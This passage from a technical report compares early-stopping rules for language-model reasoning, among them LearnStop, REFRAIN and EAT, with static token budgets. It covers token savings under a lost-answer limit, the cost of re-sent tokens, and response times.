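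Finding the correct answers may take the most work. Without them, the operator can still run a sample to the end and count how often the early answer differs from the final one. The two answers differ on every lost question, so this count is an upper limit on the losses. If 4% of the answers differ, at most 4% of the sampled questions were lost. The same runs show how long the full traces have become. A clear increase since calibration is a warning, because many rules failed on longer traces. Dong and colleagues didn't test any method for detecting a change, so how well such warnings work is unknown. Until the operator has enough labelled questions to recalibrate, the safe course is to turn early stopping off.

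## Do stopping rules save more than a plain token limit?

An operator can certify, audit and recalibrate a static token budget just as they would a stopping rule. The budget needs no phrase list, confidence score or classifier, and only one trial answer per question. A stopping rule is worth the added complexity only if it saves more tokens than the best static budget that loses as few answers.

Comparing a stopping rule with full reasoning doesn't show whether it saves more than a plain token limit. LearnStop, the classifier that Dong and colleagues train on trial answers, saved 50.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens on GSM8K and 19.2% on MMLU-Pro, under a 5% limit on lost questions. A static token budget under the same 5% limit saved 33.6% and 33.4%, so the classifier saved more on GSM8K, but an operator would do better without it on MMLU-Pro.

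### REFRAIN against three token limits

Sun and colleagues tested REFRAIN against three fixed token limits on each benchmark, using Qwen3-8B. Each entry lists the token limit, if there is one, followed by accuracy and total tokens in millions.

| Benchmark | Shortest limit | Middle limit | Longest limit | REFRAIN | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 512: 76.1%, 0.88 | 1,024: 89.8%, 1.40 | 1,536: 92.3%, 1.81 | 94.5%, 1.68 | 94.2%, 2.62 |
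| MATH-500 | 1,024: 69.2%, 0.60 | 2,048: 80.8%, 1.05 | 3,072: 84.2%, 1.41 | 91.2%, 1.61 | 91.4%, 2.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 256: 80.0%, 0.38 | 512: 82.6%, 0.76 | 768: 82.8%, 1.03 | 84.0%, 0.76 | 83.1%, 1.66 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2,048: 40.9%, 0.42 | 4,096: 51.5%, 0.83 | 8,192: 54.0%, 1.38 | 60.1%, 1.42 | 53.5%, 1.81 |

The evidence for REFRAIN is strongest on MATH-500. No token limit in the table uses as many tokens as REFRAIN, so the comparison needs an estimate. A straight line between the 3,072-token limit and full reasoning gives about 85% accuracy at REFRAIN's 1.61 million tokens, and so does a logarithmic curve of the kind Sun and colleagues fitted. REFRAIN scores about six points higher, or about 30 more problems solved.

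On GSM8K, REFRAIN got 30 more answers right than the longest limit (1,536 tokens) while using 7% fewer tokens overall. But Qwen3-8B with no reasoning trace also did slightly better than that limit. It got 92.5% right with 0.48 million tokens, while the limit used almost four times as many. REFRAIN got 27 more answers right than this, but used 1.2 million more tokens, about 44,000 per additional correct answer.

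The other two benchmarks provide little evidence either way. On CommonsenseQA, REFRAIN got 17 more of the 1,221 questions right than the 512-token limit, which used as many tokens, but its score fell to that limit's level when Sun and colleagues reworded the prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, the longest limit saved 24% of the tokens and matched the accuracy of full reasoning, while REFRAIN saved 22%. REFRAIN scored six points higher than that limit, but its nearly equal lead over full reasoning disappeared with other prompt wordings.

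### One limit against a learned rule

Testing only three round-number limits per benchmark doesn't show whether a better-chosen limit would have done as well. Dong and colleagues considered every multiple of 128 tokens up to 1,024 and every multiple of 256 beyond that. Among the limits that passed the test for a 5% lost-correct risk, they deployed the one that used the fewest tokens. When they allowed only the 14 lengths at which LearnStop takes trial answers, the static limit saved 2.7 points less on average. Comparing a stopping rule with a badly chosen limit therefore overstates the rule's advantage.

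LearnStop had to pass the same test. At each checkpoint, a logistic regression combines the trace's length so far, the confidence and entropy of the trial answer, the stability of the answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait". Dong and colleagues trained it on up to 500 separate labelled questions and averaged the results over 50 random splits into calibration and test questions. The table shows the share of tokens saved, with Dong and colleagues' four single signals, certified together, in the last column.

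| Benchmark | Model | Wrong with full reasoning | Static budget | LearnStop | Four single signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 4% | 34.1% | 45.7% | 19.8% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 3% | 33.6% | 50.6% | 38.5% |
| GSM8K | R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 17% | 16.5% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K | R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 34% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 8% | 13.7% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
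| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 6% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 10.2% |
| MATH-500 | R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 12% | 22.9% | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| MATH-500 | R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 27% | 21.2% | 14.9% | 9.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 31.1% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 18% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | R1 distillation, Qwen 7B | 41% | 24.2% | 19.8% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 40% | 30.2% | 23.9% | 16.5% |
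| AQuA | Qwen3-8B | 10% | 18.7% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 37% | 4.7% | 19.2% | 6.1% |

The average savings were nearly the same, at 20.5% for the static budget and 22.7% for LearnStop. But LearnStop led by 10.4 to 17.0 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, and the static budget led by 4.4 to 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro.

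The mathematics result held up better when Dong and colleagues resampled the traces. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, LearnStop's lead stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points across three samples. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, LearnStop led by 3.4 points in one of three samples.

The single signals did much worse. Certified together, they trailed the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations and averaged 12.5%. Sharing the error budget among four signals explains some of this but not most of it, since answer convergence trailed in 14 combinations even when certified alone. Dong and colleagues computed the signals at their own checkpoints and didn't rerun systems such as DEER, so the result is stronger evidence against this kind of signal than against any particular program.

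Dong and colleagues added a hard limit to LearnStop, but the combination saved 5.5 points less on average than whichever of the two did better alone. They tried only five limits, and each version had a sixth of the error budget. It worked better to certify both kinds of rule and choose the one that used fewer tokens on the calibration questions, which saved 23.7% on average. Always using the static budget would save up to 17.0 points less than the better rule, and always using LearnStop would save up to 14.3 points less.

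LearnStop also needs labelled training questions. Where it leads, it takes 2,170 to 5,210 requests to save as many tokens as recording a full training set uses, not counting the work of finding correct answers. With 50 training questions, it kept 15.0 points of its 17.0-point lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but only 4.3 of 11.5 points on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B.

### Why a plain limit does so well

Much of the static budget's advantage on MMLU-Pro comes from questions the model would have failed anyway, where stopping early doesn't count against the 5% allowance. The Llama distillation fails 40% of MMLU-Pro questions with full reasoning, and these account for 19.8 of the 30.2 points that the static budget saves and 16.2 of the 23.9 that LearnStop saves.

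Dong and colleagues trained LearnStop to recognise that stopping is safe on these questions, but its inputs don't seem to contain that information. The model may give an uncertain, changing answer to a question that it will solve in another 2,000 tokens or to one that it will never solve. A token limit stops both kinds at the same point, and on MMLU-Pro the gain on the unsolvable questions outweighs the few losses. Removing the confidence inputs from LearnStop raised its savings on MMLU-Pro for all four models, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. For three of the models, a classifier that used only the length of the trace saved at least as much as the full version. Such a classifier is a static budget, because it gives every question the same score at a given checkpoint.

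Wang and colleagues tested EAT, their entropy rule, against fixed limits from 250 to 10,000 tokens. EAT needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, up to 21% fewer on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, however, they kept only the questions that the model eventually solved reliably. On the others, EAT often ran to the maximum length because the entropy never became steady. They disclose this filter, but it removes the questions on which a fixed limit saves tokens without risk, and a service can't filter its traffic this way.

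### Answers that settle late

A plain token limit does badly when a few questions need far more reasoning than the rest. An answer settles at the first checkpoint where the trial answer is correct and stays correct at every later checkpoint. On MMLU-Pro, at least half of the Qwen3 models' correct answers had settled before any reasoning, and nine in ten had settled by about 3,000 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a tenth of Qwen3-8B's correct answers settled only after 7,524 tokens, more than the 6,809 in its average trace.

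A single token limit has to leave room for answers that settle late, so the certified budgets on GPQA-Diamond are long and save under 5%. LearnStop can stop earlier on the other questions. The same probably happens on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, where half of the correct answers had settled by 768 tokens but a tenth needed more than 3,336.

LearnStop's lead in mathematics with Qwen3 depends on using several signals together. Its savings fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points without the confidence inputs and 5.6 without the length inputs. No single group of inputs, used alone, beat the static budget's average savings of 24.9% on these four combinations.

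Subject matter doesn't determine which method saves more, and neither does the failure rate alone. On the mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering questions within MMLU-Pro, the static budget still saved more for three of the four models. The Qwen3 models fail more than a third of GPQA-Diamond, yet LearnStop saves more there.

The better rule also depends on the tolerance for losses, and it changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, LearnStop led by 14.6 points at 5% but trailed by 3.6 at 20%, because the looser limit allowed a smaller static budget that missed the late answers. With the same model on MMLU-Pro, LearnStop went from trailing by 14.3 points to leading by 2.0 as the limit rose.

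### Why REFRAIN and LearnStop can't be ranked

On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, REFRAIN saved 39% of the tokens and lost less accuracy than LearnStop, which saved 25%, but these results don't show that REFRAIN is the better rule.

Sun and colleagues report the net change in accuracy, so a correct answer that REFRAIN loses can be offset by one that it gains. LearnStop has to keep lost answers under 5%, regardless of how many it gains. Nobody has tested whether REFRAIN would meet that 5% limit.

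The two teams also count tokens differently. Sun and colleagues include the response that the model writes after its trace, while Dong and colleagues mostly compare short forced answers with each other. When Dong and colleagues used the model's usual response as the reference, LearnStop's saving on this benchmark rose from 25.2% to 34.5%, and the static budget's rose from 13.7% to 22.2%. REFRAIN's typical saving across its runs was about 36%, so most of its apparent lead over LearnStop may come from the difference in counting.

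A fair ranking would require running both rules on the same traces. Dong and colleagues offer other researchers the trial answers but not the text of the traces, which REFRAIN needs.

### The price of asking for an answer

So far the comparison has counted only generated tokens. Where the server can't branch from a stored trace, re-sent text adds to the bill. Dong and colleagues write the cost of stopping at checkpoint $j$ as

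$$c=B_j+\sum_{k\le j}\ell_k+p\left[\sum_{k\le j}(P+B_k)+\sum_{k<j}(P+B_k)\right]$$

Here $B_k$ is the length of the trace at checkpoint $k$, $\ell_k$ is the length of the trial answer there, $P$ is the length of the prompt, and $p$ is the price of a re-sent token relative to a generated one. The brackets cover the calls that ask for answers, then the calls that resume the trace.

They consider three values of the price $p$. With a stored trace, $p$ is 0. If input costs a quarter as much as output, $p$ is 0.25 at the normal input price. An interface that discounts recently processed text might charge a tenth of that price, which makes $p$ 0.025.

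Suppose the program stops at 768 tokens in the age problem from the start of the report. It can take trial answers at six checkpoints on the way, or only one answer at the end, as a static budget would. The table leaves out the prompt tokens, which add a little to each call.

| Price of a re-sent token | Six trial answers | One trial answer | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 796 | 773 | 1,065 |
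| 0.025 | 879 | 792 | 1,065 |
| 0.25 | 1,628 | 965 | 1,065 |

The single cut saves 9% even at the full input price. The static budget's savings also depend much less on the price over whole benchmarks. The table below shows the savings for Qwen3-32B at the 5% risk limit, with LearnStop using all 14 checkpoints. The last column shows the savings when the calibration questions are used to choose among static budgets and four LearnStop schedules, three with fewer checkpoints.

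| Benchmark | Price of a re-sent token | Static budget | LearnStop | Chosen on calibration questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| GSM8K | 0.025 | 32.6% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.25 | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 33.4% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.025 | 32.6% | 5.3% | 30.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.25 | 25.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

The zeros mean that no certified threshold was cheaper than full reasoning.

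On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, LearnStop's lead disappears at a price between 0.026 and 0.079. A discounted interface at 0.025 is just below that range, and a full-price one is far above it. Using fewer checkpoints raises the break-even price, which is 0.34 on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B when there are four checkpoints, at 0, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. But using fewer checkpoints also loses much of the saving when branching is free. With two, LearnStop saved 23.7% on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, less than half of what it saved with 14.

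The length of the trial answers also affects the saving. Some models add an explanation after the answer unless the program stops them at the first line break. When Dong and colleagues counted 48 tokens for every trial answer, LearnStop's saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B fell from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the static budget's 33.1%.

REFRAIN's stop rule doesn't require trial answers during reasoning, so these prices should hardly affect it. The program can read the trace as it arrives and ask for one answer at the end.

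### Running time

Stopping rules can cut running time by less than they cut tokens. In two tests by Sun and colleagues, REFRAIN cut tokens by 54% and running time by about 40% with Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, and tokens by 45% and running time by 28% with gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K. They attribute the gap to the program interrupting the model after each paragraph, because each restart adds a delay and prevents full reuse of the stored computation. They consider this overhead unavoidable when a program generates text in segments, and suspect that it is worse for mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-20b, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

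Their own figures don't support the suspicion. Time per generated token rose by about 30% in both tests, as much for the ordinary model as for the mixture of experts.

Dong and colleagues found almost no overhead from interrupting the model. They served Qwen3-8B with vLLM, software for handling many requests at once, and sent it 16 requests at a time. LearnStop interrupted each MATH-500 trace 9.6 times on average, yet its time per token stayed within 2% of that of full reasoning. It used 80% of the tokens and took 80% of the time. When they stopped the server from storing earlier text, so it had to process the trace again at every interruption, the time per token rose by only 4% on MATH-500 and 2% on MMLU-Pro, because processing existing text is much faster than writing new text.

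The delay in Sun and colleagues' tests therefore probably comes from using the general-purpose Transformers library and from pausing the model at every paragraph. The delay may be avoidable, because a sentence encoder could compare the paragraphs while the model keeps writing.

Results for trial-answer methods also depend on the setup. DEER cut running time by 28% to 40% compared with full reasoning in its designers' tests, but Min and colleagues found it slower. In their tests, PUMA's detector took about 1% of the running time or less, and its trial answers took 0.2 to 0.57 seconds per question.

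The average also hides which users wait less. Dong and colleagues give the median response time and the 90th percentile, the time that a tenth of requests exceed:

| Policy | MATH-500, median | MATH-500, 90th percentile | MMLU-Pro, median | MMLU-Pro, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 40 s | 119 s | 31 s | 139 s |
| Static budget | 41 s | 117 s | 32 s | 48 s |
| LearnStop | 31 s | 86 s | 21 s | 63 s |

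On MMLU-Pro, the static budget left the time for a typical request unchanged and cut the time for slow ones by almost two thirds. LearnStop also shortened the typical request, by about a third. An operator who has promised a maximum waiting time may prefer the static budget even where LearnStop saves more tokens. These times were measured on one type of server with 167 questions per benchmark, which is too few to compare the accuracy of the policies.

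### When the provider hides the trace

All of this assumes that someone can watch the reasoning and stop it. Sun and colleagues note that REFRAIN can't be applied externally to a service that returns only the final answer. It would have no reasoning text to compare and no unfinished trace from which to request a trial answer.

Wang and colleagues could apply EAT to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its interface returned the full reasoning, and they knew of no other closed model that did. A small local model computed each entropy value before the next stretch of about 100 tokens arrived, so the checks added no delay. On each of the three AIME problems they timed, stopping where EAT indicated saved at least a minute.

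A provider that hides the trace can still use a stopping rule, because its servers have the text, the probabilities and the activations. The customer can at most set a token limit, if the provider offers one.
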